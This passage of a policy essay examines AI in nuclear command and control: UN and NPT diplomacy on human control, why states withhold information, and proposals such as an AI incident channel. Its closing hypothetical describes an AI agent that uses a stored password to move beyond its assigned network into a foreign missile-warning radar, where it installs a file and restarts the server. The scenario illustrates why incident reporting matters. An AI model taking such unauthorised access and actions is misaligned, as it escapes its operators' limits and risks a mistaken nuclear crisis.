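The American, British and French reason is less convincing. The resolution does mention benefits, though only for disarmament, and it omits the possibility that AI could catch false alarms. But Australia voted in favour despite a similar complaint, and Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities, so wanting more balance does not fully explain voting against. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. They may also have disliked the request to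 publish how they carry out their policies.

A second vote on the same day supports this interpretation for Britain and France. The Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, and both countries co-sponsored it. They were apparently willing to have the UN discuss armed forces' use of AI, but not the use of AI in nuclear command.

The United States opposed both resolutions, though it had supported a similar text on military AI in 2024. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the US delegation as calling attempts to settle AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The delegation objected to the forum, so different wording would probably not have changed its vote.

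Besides the votes against, the Assembly obtained a restatement of the three Western nuclear powers' joint 2022 pledge on human control, which France delivered on their behalf in its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025). The United States had first joined the pledge under President Biden, so Chinese and Russian planners now had a public statement that it still held under President Trump.

According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate also said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India takes part in neither the P5 meetings nor the American-Chinese talks, so those could not have produced the statement. Like the Lima sentence, India's statement covers only the decision itself.

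Mexico had softened the draft to win support. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway. The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again in autumn 2026. No report of a vote on a new text had appeared by early December, though one may have taken place without attracting much attention.

### A sentence disappears from the NPT draft

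NPT members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. Review Conferences seek consensus, so even one government can block a final document. In the General Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution even if every nuclear-armed state opposes it.

The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft early and kept revising it. Viet spoke of four versions, as does *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), but Flatoff and Kimball call the last one the fifth. The document numbers suggest that there were five. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) lists a Draft Zero and the first three revisions, and the final text was numbered Rev.4. Viet may have counted only the revisions.

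The first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. It also mentioned two dangers that a promise of human control does not address: the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, and interference with communications and command. The second revision called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks of AI.

On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, Viet issued a third revision that replaced all mention of human control with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The fourth revision kept that language. It would have allowed the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss AI, which they could already do, without committing them to any position on it.

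The third revision weakened another passage that might have mattered more in a crisis. The second had encouraged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert and to agree on notifications and data exchanges, but the third contained only a request that they "explore voluntary measures". A notice about a malfunctioning drone could help a duty officer interpret what appeared on the radar, much more than another general promise of human control would.

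Sethi and Samudra report that Russia objected to the wording on human control as unnecessary. Support for some version of it had been unusually broad and included Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Cambodia's delegate said that nobody could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. That is possible, but the public evidence shows an objection only from Russia. The United States, Britain and France had repeated their own promise less than seven months earlier, and China had accepted the Lima sentence. Viet was also trying to save the document by shortening it, and cut its operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 in a single revision, so one firm objection could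 have been enough for him to drop the sentence. But the other four may not have tried hard to keep it. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

### Why the conference failed

The conference failed for reasons other than the dispute over AI. The draft no longer contained the words on human control when Viet announced on 22 May that there was no consensus, and he never put the document to a decision. He said there were difficulties with more than one part of the text, but called a paragraph on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse. That paragraph stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks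 on its nuclear facilities.

If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the NPT conference might have adopted by consensus the fourth revision, which contained nothing about human control. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said his country had been ready to accept that revision.

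When the document failed, countries without nuclear weapons lost something more useful, a procedure for questioning the five nuclear powers about their national reports. The third revision would have given each power a separate session at future Review Conferences to discuss its report in person. The UN's disarmament office would have collected other members' questions beforehand and passed them on. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete part of the draft and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept such a procedure.

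Such a session would suit questions that promises of human control leave unanswered. New Zealand could ask whether Britain's "political control" applies to the software that processes warning data, and Britain could answer yes or no without describing the software. Britain could also refuse to answer, but the other members would see it refuse.

On the last day, the United States tried to save these provisions by proposing a separate decision on improving the review process. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed taking one part out of the package, and Viet found no consensus. The next Review Conference will not take place until 2031.

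### Reports and summits

Secretary-General António Guterres published the UN's first report on military AI in June 2025, after the General Assembly had asked for states' views. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) count 49 submissions, 31 of them from governments, or only about one UN member in six. A similar request on autonomous weapons the year before drew replies from 73 states. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) says on its page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that the submissions are public, so a rival can read what each government chose to say.

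The governments that replied saw AI as a way to improve threat detection and decision-making, but worried about miscalculation and the loss of human control. They set out 11 priorities for further talks, including agreed definitions and measures to build confidence. In Bruun and colleagues' list, none of the 11 deals specifically with nuclear weapons. Guterres, however, used his own conclusions to urge every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. Like the Lima sentence, his recommendation covers only the decision to use the weapons.

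The broader resolution of December 2025 scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026 to discuss the report. Governments, the Red Cross, academics and companies could attend. Participants were to share views on all of military AI, of which nuclear command is a small part, and the UN's disarmament office was to write a summary for the autumn session. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had voted against the resolution.

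Governments also discuss military AI outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. The document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, repeated the Western promise of human control over nuclear decisions almost word for word. About 60 countries endorsed it. China did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

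The United States introduced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. That version included the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but Washington removed it before other governments joined in November. One possible reason is that the promise did not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and that Washington wanted as many of them as possible to sign. The declaration still covers testing and training practices for military AI in general, which a government could apply to a warning system, but it contains no specific promise about nuclear command.

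The Seoul document kept the nuclear promise at a meeting without Russia, whereas the NPT conference dropped similar words after Russia objected. A small forum of willing countries can agree on stronger language, but that language gives no information about what absent governments will do. A Chinese or Russian officer facing an alarm would learn no more from the Seoul text than from the promise Western powers had already made.

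The same difficulty is worse for countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans them. Its 75 parties ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and they mentioned both nuclear command and early-warning systems. But according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so no state with a nuclear command system was there to answer questions.

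### Does public pressure help?

Supporters of public debate can cite government statements from October and November 2025. Mexico's draft did not change American or Indian policy, but it prompted both governments to state their policies publicly. A regular debate would also create a public record, which the closed P5 meetings do not, and make changes in policy easier to notice. If Washington promised human control of warning and advice one year but mentioned only the final decision the next, Chinese officials could ask why.

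Open forums can also work on definitions, though slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than ten years, mostly in Geneva. By 2025 most of them supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the human role to vary with the situation. India and Israel still had reservations, in part because it was unclear whether the phrase covered the design of a weapon as well as its use. Those talks concern how the laws of war apply to weapons, so nuclear officials could not copy the phrase unchanged. They could still learn from the arguments about it, which revealed a disagreement that would have been hidden if governments had agreed only on the words "human control".

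The same talks also show that open forums can require little of powerful states. About 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 with a promise to work on possible rules for another two years, but no commitment to make them binding. Nuclear command is more secret than most of the weapons discussed there, so governments will probably resist binding rules on it at least as strongly.

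Critics argue that public votes harden positions, and there is some evidence for this. Britain and France have voted against a text that largely matches their own policy, and their diplomats would have to explain any change of vote. A rival that saw only the result might wrongly conclude that they had abandoned human control. Speakers in these meetings also mix AI with older disputes. In the statement renewing their promise of human control, Western states also criticised an unnamed nuclear power, clearly China, for an "opaque build-up". But the American case is weak evidence of hardening, because the US vote on military AI changed after a new president took office. The Russian case is weak too, because Russia had given its main objections before the committee voted.

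The objection about secrecy is stronger, but it applies only to certain information. A government cannot safely tell the General Assembly which fault makes its radar software report a false attack, so it would have to share that confidentially, for example through a risk reduction centre. A runaway drone would also have to be reported elsewhere, because a committee might not meet for months. But a government can safely say in public whether a person must check a computer's warning before it reaches the president, and the resolution asks for this kind of information.

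Countries without nuclear weapons would therefore do better to ask narrow questions than to repeat the demand for human control. Governments will find it harder to be vague when asked whether an operator can stop an automated retaliation system, or whether their promise of human control covers intelligence summaries written by a language model. A government that refuses to answer will still leave its rivals guessing, and its refusal does not prove that it is hiding something dangerous. The next NPT preparatory meeting is not until 2028, so for now the best place to ask is the General Assembly's First Committee, which meets every autumn.

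## Why do states hold information back?

A government that refuses to describe its warning software may be hiding something dangerous or may have ordinary reasons to keep quiet, and rivals can easily confuse the two. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to restart them later, but it kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. Washington was trying to get him overthrown, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors searching his palaces for weapons would have learned how his guards worked.

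### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model a deal between a state that could secretly arm and a state that watches it. Let τ be the chance that the watching state detects cheating in a given period. It must be high enough that cheating does not pay. But admitting inspectors, which raises τ, can also expose bases and weaknesses. If the watching state learns too much, it may do better by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the deal. A deal that depends on inspections or other cooperation is therefore possible only if some level of openness satisfies both limits:

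$$\tau_{\min}\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}$$

If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal will work, even though both states would be better off with one. The states can do without inspections if the watching state's own satellites and spies already provide the minimum.

The minimum depends on how quickly a state could cheat and how much it would gain. Leaving out the small discount that the model applies to later periods, cheating does not pay if

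$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\ \ge\ \lambda G-k$$

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most the deal could offer the cheater, who would lose it if discovered. For example, if G is 60, S is 20 and k is 1, the watching state needs at least a 17% chance of detecting secret arming that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the state needs at least a 79% chance of detecting it. This makes software hard to cover in a deal, because engineers can replace a program overnight, whereas a battleship takes years to build.

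Battleships were among the few weapons that the great powers managed to limit between the world wars. Spies and newspapers could follow their construction, so the naval treaties did not include inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and the powers reached no agreement on air forces. During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missiles easier to count.

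States also make a political decision about how much checking is enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but there was no technical way to show that seven visits were enough and three were not. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

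### A missile count and a warning program

Missile silos are large and fixed, so satellites can photograph them without the owner's help, and an agreement on their number requires little extra openness. Mobile missiles are harder to count because they can move at night. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time and settled for close monitoring of one factory, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

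Suppose Russia promises that an officer will check every alarm from its warning program before it reaches the president. To detect a violation, American inspectors would have to watch the program in operation, confirm that it was the version in regular use, and return often. Inspectors would also learn which sensors feed the program and how strong a signal triggers an alarm, which an attacker could use to hide a launch. Because inspectors would need to see more than Russia could safely show, the two countries probably could not agree on full inspection of warning software today.

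Daley finds a milder version of this problem in the computers that train advanced AI. A data centre is easy to see, but its computers may be used for both commercial products and secret military programmes. He compares this with biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology for monitoring an agreement does not always make the agreement easier to reach. Daley describes a cycle that can develop: a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the deal demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because the rival can use it to draw conclusions from data that seemed harmless, including data stored years earlier. For example, a long series of routine fault reports might reveal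 when a radar is usually out of service.

Some writers think the technical problem gets too much attention. *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German-language commentary in IPG-Journal, blames a lack of political will instead and points out that New START inspectors never saw all of either arsenal. On this view, governments would need to submit only their riskiest models for testing. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise observes that two rivals must want a deal before its enforcement matters, and that they do not seem to want one now. Both points are fair, but in nuclear command, states are least willing to show their riskiest models.

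Many useful exchanges do not require inspections, whereas the model concerns agreements that one side might gain by breaking. For example, a state can use a lesson from another state's past failure without inspecting anything abroad, because it can check its own equipment. The trade-off is therefore a strong argument against promising to open warning systems to inspectors, but a weak one against discussing how those systems fail.

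### Keeping a rival guessing

Nuclear-armed states see AI as a way to keep an advantage. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) gives this as the reason they stay vague about their progress. States also stay vague to deter attack. An attacker that does not know how many of the target's missiles would survive a first strike, or how fast the target could respond, has more reason to hold back. This matters most to states with small forces.

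Jon Wolfsthal, who handled arms control in the Obama White House, rejects part of this reasoning. In Progressive Hub's *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, he calls it "nonsensical" to think that publishing the number of American warheads would help a rival. He says the United States has a retaliatory force that would survive an attack and should be open about it. His argument is convincing for a country with thousands of warheads and submarines that are hard to find, but a Pakistani general, whose force is much smaller and based on land, could reasonably disagree.

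Hiding where launchers are protects them, but hiding whether a computer could start a retaliatory strike has a less certain effect. It might make a rival more cautious in peacetime. In a crisis, it could also give the rival a reason to destroy the command system before the system acts on a false alarm.

North Korea has made such a threat in public. Under a law it adopted in September 2022, its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the command system. "Automatically" could mean that a machine would fire, or that officers have standing orders to do so. Either way, the threat would deter an attack on the leadership. If North Korea said that officers would make a final check before any launch, it would keep most of the deterrent effect, and other countries would have less reason to fear that a broken sensor could start a war.

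### What American law forbids

American officials cannot tell China or Russia whatever they think would be useful. In 1999 Congress passed a law against "inappropriate exposure" of the Chinese military to certain American operations. The law also required reports on contacts with Chinese forces, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (Zhou, 2015) lists nuclear operations and surveillance among the 12 restricted areas.

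The American defence secretary could allow an exchange by judging that it was not inappropriate. Zhou, a fellow of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, also complained that the Americans used this power when they wanted to learn about China's nuclear, space and cyber forces, but cited the law when China asked about something they preferred to hide. Chinese officers could use the law too, by telling American visitors that the nuclear talks they wanted were inappropriate under American rules. Zhou had an interest in presenting the law as unfair, but a rule that one side can waive at will gives the other side an easy excuse to refuse.

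The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* also bars the Pentagon from spending money to give Russia or China classified missile-defence information, or data on the speed of U.S. interceptors when their engines burn out. Congress added China to this ban in December 2024. The ban exempts "information regarding ballistic missile early warning", the kind most relevant to a false alarm. The exemption does not declassify anything, so officials would still need permission to share secret details.

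American officials have obtained permission to show classified information to Russians before. Vice Admiral Syring of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that his agency had sought this permission three times between 2007 and 2011, for information about missile-defence tests. According to his account, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Russian visitors could look and listen under controlled conditions, and they attended two of the tests. The agency never asked to do the same for China. American law makes disclosure slow and politically awkward, but a determined administration can still do it.

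States sometimes withhold information to protect their intelligence sources. If Washington told Moscow that a third country was feeding false data to a Russian radar, it might expose an agent, or a weakness in Russia's own network that American spies were using. Governments can sometimes give a warning without revealing the source. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning to attack large gatherings in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly compared such warnings to blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Without knowing the source, Putin had little reason to trust the warning.

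### Promises that nobody can check

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, argues that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat while the rule of law holds the United States and its allies to their word. Chinese officials are also suspicious. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that AI capabilities are difficult to measure and that each government worries that restraint would give the other an advantage. If the two governments distrust each other and neither can check what the other is doing, exchanging promises may seem pointless.

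This objection is strongest for promises that a state could gain a lot by breaking. A state that secretly ignored a limit on AI for finding submarines could gain a decisive advantage, while one that lied about having an officer check every alarm would gain at most a few seconds and run a greater risk of starting a war by mistake. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating on the alarm promise is small, so that promise needs less monitoring to be credible. A leader who believed that seconds would decide a war might still see the gain as large.

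Sincere promises can also mislead if governments use the same words for different things. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) notes that experts on autonomous weapons have failed for years to agree on definitions, and fears that vague talk about AI will encourage hype and an arms race. She recommends starting with a narrow technical subject, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, in a new forum that includes technical experts.

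Three months after Rand's article appeared, the American and Chinese presidents issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons without agreeing on definitions. Governments can evidently agree on words first, though they may understand them differently. They could avoid some of this confusion by describing a procedure. A Russian or Chinese reader can understand "An officer looks at the radar data before an alarm goes to the president", however either government defines "artificial intelligence".

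### Ukraine, Taiwan and missile defence

Governments also withhold information because of disputes about other subjects. Russia suspended New START a year after invading Ukraine, China called off nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and American plans for missile defence in Poland helped prevent a joint warning centre from opening in Moscow. Rand expects the same to happen with AI if diplomats add it to nuclear meetings that are already going badly. A state might refuse to discuss its command systems unless it first received security guarantees or a rival agreed to cut its missiles.

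Some of these links are bargaining tactics, but others reflect a real military connection. A state that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has reason to want faster warning software. If the United States asked China to slow its software down, Chinese officials could reasonably ask what the United States would do about the weapons that make China want faster software. A separate agreement on software would not address those weapons.

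Hostile states can still exchange some information. An article in War on the Rocks that looks beyond the American-Russian record finds that arms control has been possible in tense times as well as in better ones. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of this, since Russia kept sending the launch notices that prevent a rival from mistaking a test for an attack. States are most likely to keep sharing information about AI during a political quarrel if withholding it would endanger them.

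### What companies know

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies are leading the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz warn that competing companies may give too little weight to national interests. Companies also build military products. Fujimoto and Benz report that contractors have developed command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how soldiers should attack a target. If this software failed, the contractor's engineers might understand the fault better than anyone in government.

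Contractors have their own reasons to keep faults private, because publishing one could help a competitor or lose them the next contract. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, list commercial secrecy among the reasons why promising tools for detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes can go unused for years. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. An official might promise a rival state full information about a model and then find that their own government does not have it.

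Involving companies also has an advantage. According to a 2026 paper from Perry World House, the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme. American and Chinese officials could compare published methods for testing a language model without requesting information from either military. This would help less with radar software that a contractor wrote for a single customer.

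### The fear of looking weak

In 1932 the British Admiralty advised against letting foreign inspectors into the country. Stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which the Admiralty thought tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. As Coe and Vaynman recount, British ministers worried about what their friends would learn as well as their enemies. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and an inspection might have shown the French that the promise was worth little.

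A government with poor warning software also has reason to keep its faults secret. If the United States admitted that its warning software had failed tests, Russia might look for ways to exploit the fault, and allies that rely on American nuclear protection might begin to doubt it. A state that is behind in AI has another reason to avoid detailed talks, because its engineers' questions could show how little they know.

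Soviet officers had long argued that foreign inspections would expose military secrets. During the missile negotiations of 1985 to 1987, the political leadership concluded that the officers were mainly concealing waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly change the balance of power. It would be useful to distinguish embarrassment from danger in the same way when deciding what to disclose about AI. A fault that engineers have already repaired is embarrassing, but one that an enemy could still trigger is dangerous, and a government has good reason to keep it secret until it is repaired.

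### Waiting until the technology is clear

States often begin to discuss a technology only after someone has built it. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil attributes this delay to secrecy. The leading state hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot see how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is caught in a competition it cannot win. Canfil tests this argument on weather-altering weapons, deep-sea missile launch systems, and data about early agreements since 1850. He finds that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect their lead to be short.

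The argument fits AI in nuclear command well. Washington and Beijing each know little about the other's software, and each may prefer to see how useful the technology becomes before promising anything. Daley reaches a similar conclusion about advance warning of large AI training projects. Both sides could want such warning if neither expected a lead to last, but a state that expected a decisive lead would refuse. Donald Trump's remark that whoever won the race for SI would win overall suggests he may expect such a lead.

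Perry World House acknowledges the problem, citing Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026) on states' wish to stay flexible while a technology is new, but it considers such obstacles overstated. It argues that what matters for nuclear risk is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which they have to fit into their training, doctrine and routines. It expects this to be slow enough for an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that remain in flux "for years rather than months".

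Much American command equipment is too old to run modern AI, which supports this view. Allison and Herzog are less confident that adoption will be slow, though they write about secret nuclear weapons programmes. Commercial AI is general-purpose and widely available, so a state may already have people who know how to use it, just as drone-racing enthusiasts formed the core of Ukraine's military drone operations. Speed also varies within one system. An air force might take ten years to approve a warning program and then update it every month. An agreement about the officer's role could last through all those updates, while one about a particular model might be out of date within a year.

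The reply from Perry World House is more convincing about whether an agreement would last than about whether states would want one. Slow absorption gives diplomats more time, but it leaves Washington unsure how far China has got, and according to Canfil, that uncertainty causes the delay. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early to limit AI, but that governments can already build confidence through openness and cooperation, even without knowing who is ahead.

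### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

No single forum would suit all four of the nuclear-armed states outside the P5.

India and Pakistan have the most experience of exchanging information with each other. Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities, which they have promised not to attack. They did so even in January 2002, when both armies had mobilised after an attack on India's parliament. They also have agreements on missile tests and nuclear accidents, and a 1991 agreement requires them to notify each other of large military exercises. On 10 May 2025, their directors of military operations used the hotline between them to arrange a ceasefire after four days of fighting.

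None of these agreements mentions AI, and a faulty drone or a false alarm from warning software could fall outside all of them. Adding a few categories to the existing notices would be simpler than creating a new channel. The main difficulty is that India also has to consider China, and the two have no comparable nuclear agreements. Anything India told Pakistan about its warning systems could reach Beijing, because Pakistan and China are close partners.

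India may have less to disclose than its rivals fear. The Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon and describes its defence AI industry as still young. But it urges India to upgrade its command systems and avoid rigid doctrines as other states adopt AI. If India follows that advice, a description of its software that is accurate today could soon mislead Pakistan.

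Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot openly explain how people control them. It could still make a general statement that machines should never decide on nuclear use, or talk privately to the United States. An Iranian officer would learn nothing from private talks, but American officials might learn enough to judge an alarming report during a crisis.

North Korea is the hardest state to exchange information with. According to Perry World House, the country has no interest in slowing the development of nuclear-capable missiles, and it stopped answering South Korea's routine hotline calls in April 2023. Other governments can still send it information, such as a notice that an American bomber exercise will stay outside a certain area. The notice could be useful even if North Korea doesn't reply, because its radar crews could check whether the bombers stayed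 outside that area.

### From easiest to hardest

These obstacles make some of the six kinds of information harder to share than others. The ranking below is a judgement about how hard each would be for rivals to share, regardless of its value in a crisis.

| Rank | Information | What holds it back | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | Doctrine and limits on the use of AI | The wish to keep rivals guessing | Describing a procedure and leaving out capabilities |
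| 2 | Definitions | Disagreement about AI and human control | Starting with narrow technical terms |
| 3 | Testing methods | Company secrets and the fear of improving a rival's AI | Starting from published standards |
| 4 | Lessons from past failures | Embarrassment, and faults that an attacker could imitate | Repairing the fault first |
| 5 | Notice of an incident under way | Admitting a weakness while an enemy can exploit it | Agreeing in advance what to leave out |
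| 6 (hardest) | Warning that someone else is deceiving a rival | Exposure of intelligence sources | Supplying a clue that the rival can check for itself |

States might take longer to agree on definitions than to explain their testing methods, because an engineer can describe a test without others having to approve the wording. Definitions still rank as easier because states reveal almost nothing if they fail to agree on them.

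Testing methods are harder to share when the engineers want more detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A state can fairly easily explain that a warning program should be tested with corrupted data, but working together on the tests could be harder than sharing a lesson from a past failure.

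States' incentives to report incidents vary even more. A navy that has lost control of an unmanned boat has a strong interest in reporting it before someone opens fire, and could do so almost as easily as it announces a missile launch. A government whose warning software has just failed has less reason to report it, because it would be telling its rival that it might not see an attack coming.

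## Which new exchanges could work?

Proposals for new exchanges range from a duty desk for reporting AI accidents to a treaty on nuclear command. Incident notices and reports of repaired faults are the most likely to work, because a government can use them without trusting its rival.

| Proposal | What states would share, and with whom | What it would change in a crisis | What it would reveal | Who has accepted it |
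|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Notices of AI accidents, between two rivals | The victim gets clues to check before it assumes an attack | A malfunction and some network addresses | The United States and China, without rules |
| Definitions and risk categories | Meanings of terms, with anyone | Fewer misread messages | Almost nothing | Groups of experts |
| Testing methods and failure reports | Ways to find faults, between engineers | Fewer false alarms, and crews who recognise them | Some features of the software | No government, though Scott Bessent expects to share testing practices with China |
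| Pledge on AI attacks against nuclear command | A promise, between rivals or among all nine nuclear-armed states | Little directly, but fewer accidental intrusions | Little, unless states list the protected networks | No government |
| Joint warning centre | Launch data, among two or three states | A second opinion on an alarm | Gaps in each side's sensors | The United States and Russia, for a centre that never opened |
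| CATALINK | Leaders' messages, among many states | Contact continues if ordinary lines fail | Very little | No nuclear-armed state, as far as is publicly known |
| Joint crisis exercises | Reactions to an invented crisis, between officials or experts | Officers know how a rival might read a message | Habits of decision-making | Unofficial groups |
| Treaty on AI in nuclear command | Binding limits, ideally among all nine | Depends on the limits | Depends on the inspections | Nobel laureates and others, but no government |

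### Who should run an incident channel?

Outside experts have described how an AI incident channel might work in more detail than the two governments that promised one. Some of this work comes from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since October 2019. The dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026, according to CISS. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Brookings (2025) notes that the participants agreed on human control of nuclear launch before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it in Lima. American officials had also been pressing for the same statement, so the timing does not prove that the experts persuaded the two leaders.

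In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented proposals from two participants. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times reported on them.

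A government could use Jiang's hotline to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because engineers may need days to find the cause, while the other side may have minutes to decide what to do.

Jiang would give the hotline to the armed forces, but Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels are more likely to disrupt military contacts than civilian ones. They note that calls on the existing defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, supported by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with the large AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator.

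A civilian desk might keep operating through a political quarrel, and its staff would understand commercial AI, but they could not tell a radar crew what had happened without a line to the military. The best arrangement is probably a civilian desk that must forward any message about a warning system to the military command centre within minutes.

Elmgren and Koh expect some Americans to object that China would demand concessions for taking part. They reply that neither government would want to withhold participation to win concessions if both feared AI accidents about equally. One sign of China's concern is that its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

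They would also exclude clearly hostile acts by a state and keep arguments about blame off the channel. This makes sense for routine use, but the victim of an intrusion cannot know at first whether it was hostile. States would have to accept a notice on the sender's word and leave questions of blame for later.

### An agent in the wrong network

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Averia and Borovia, are in a border dispute. Averia's defence ministry tells an AI agent to find and repair a flaw in software from a radar supplier that also sells weather radars in Borovia. The agent finds a stored password on the supplier's server, uses it to enter a Borovian weather office's network, and from there reaches the maintenance network of a missile-warning radar. It treats the radar's server as another machine to repair, so it installs a file on the server and restarts it. The radar picture goes blank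 for 40 seconds.

Borovian officers discover a foreign intruder in their warning network just after losing sight of part of the sky. An enemy preparing a first strike might try to blind the radar in the same way. In Averia, engineers reading the agent's log notice the mistake at 02:31 and stop the agent five minutes later. Their government could then send this notice:

> We are sending this message at 02:40. At 02:10 an AI agent run by our defence ministry entered computers in your country without authorisation. Those computers may include part of a missile-warning system, so please alert its crew now. At 02:36 we stopped the only copy of the agent we know of, and we are looking for others. The agent used the four network addresses and the account name listed below. It installed one file, whose digital fingerprint is attached, and restarted at least one server at 02:22. We do not yet know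 everything it changed. Our duty engineer is available on this line. We will write again at 03:00.

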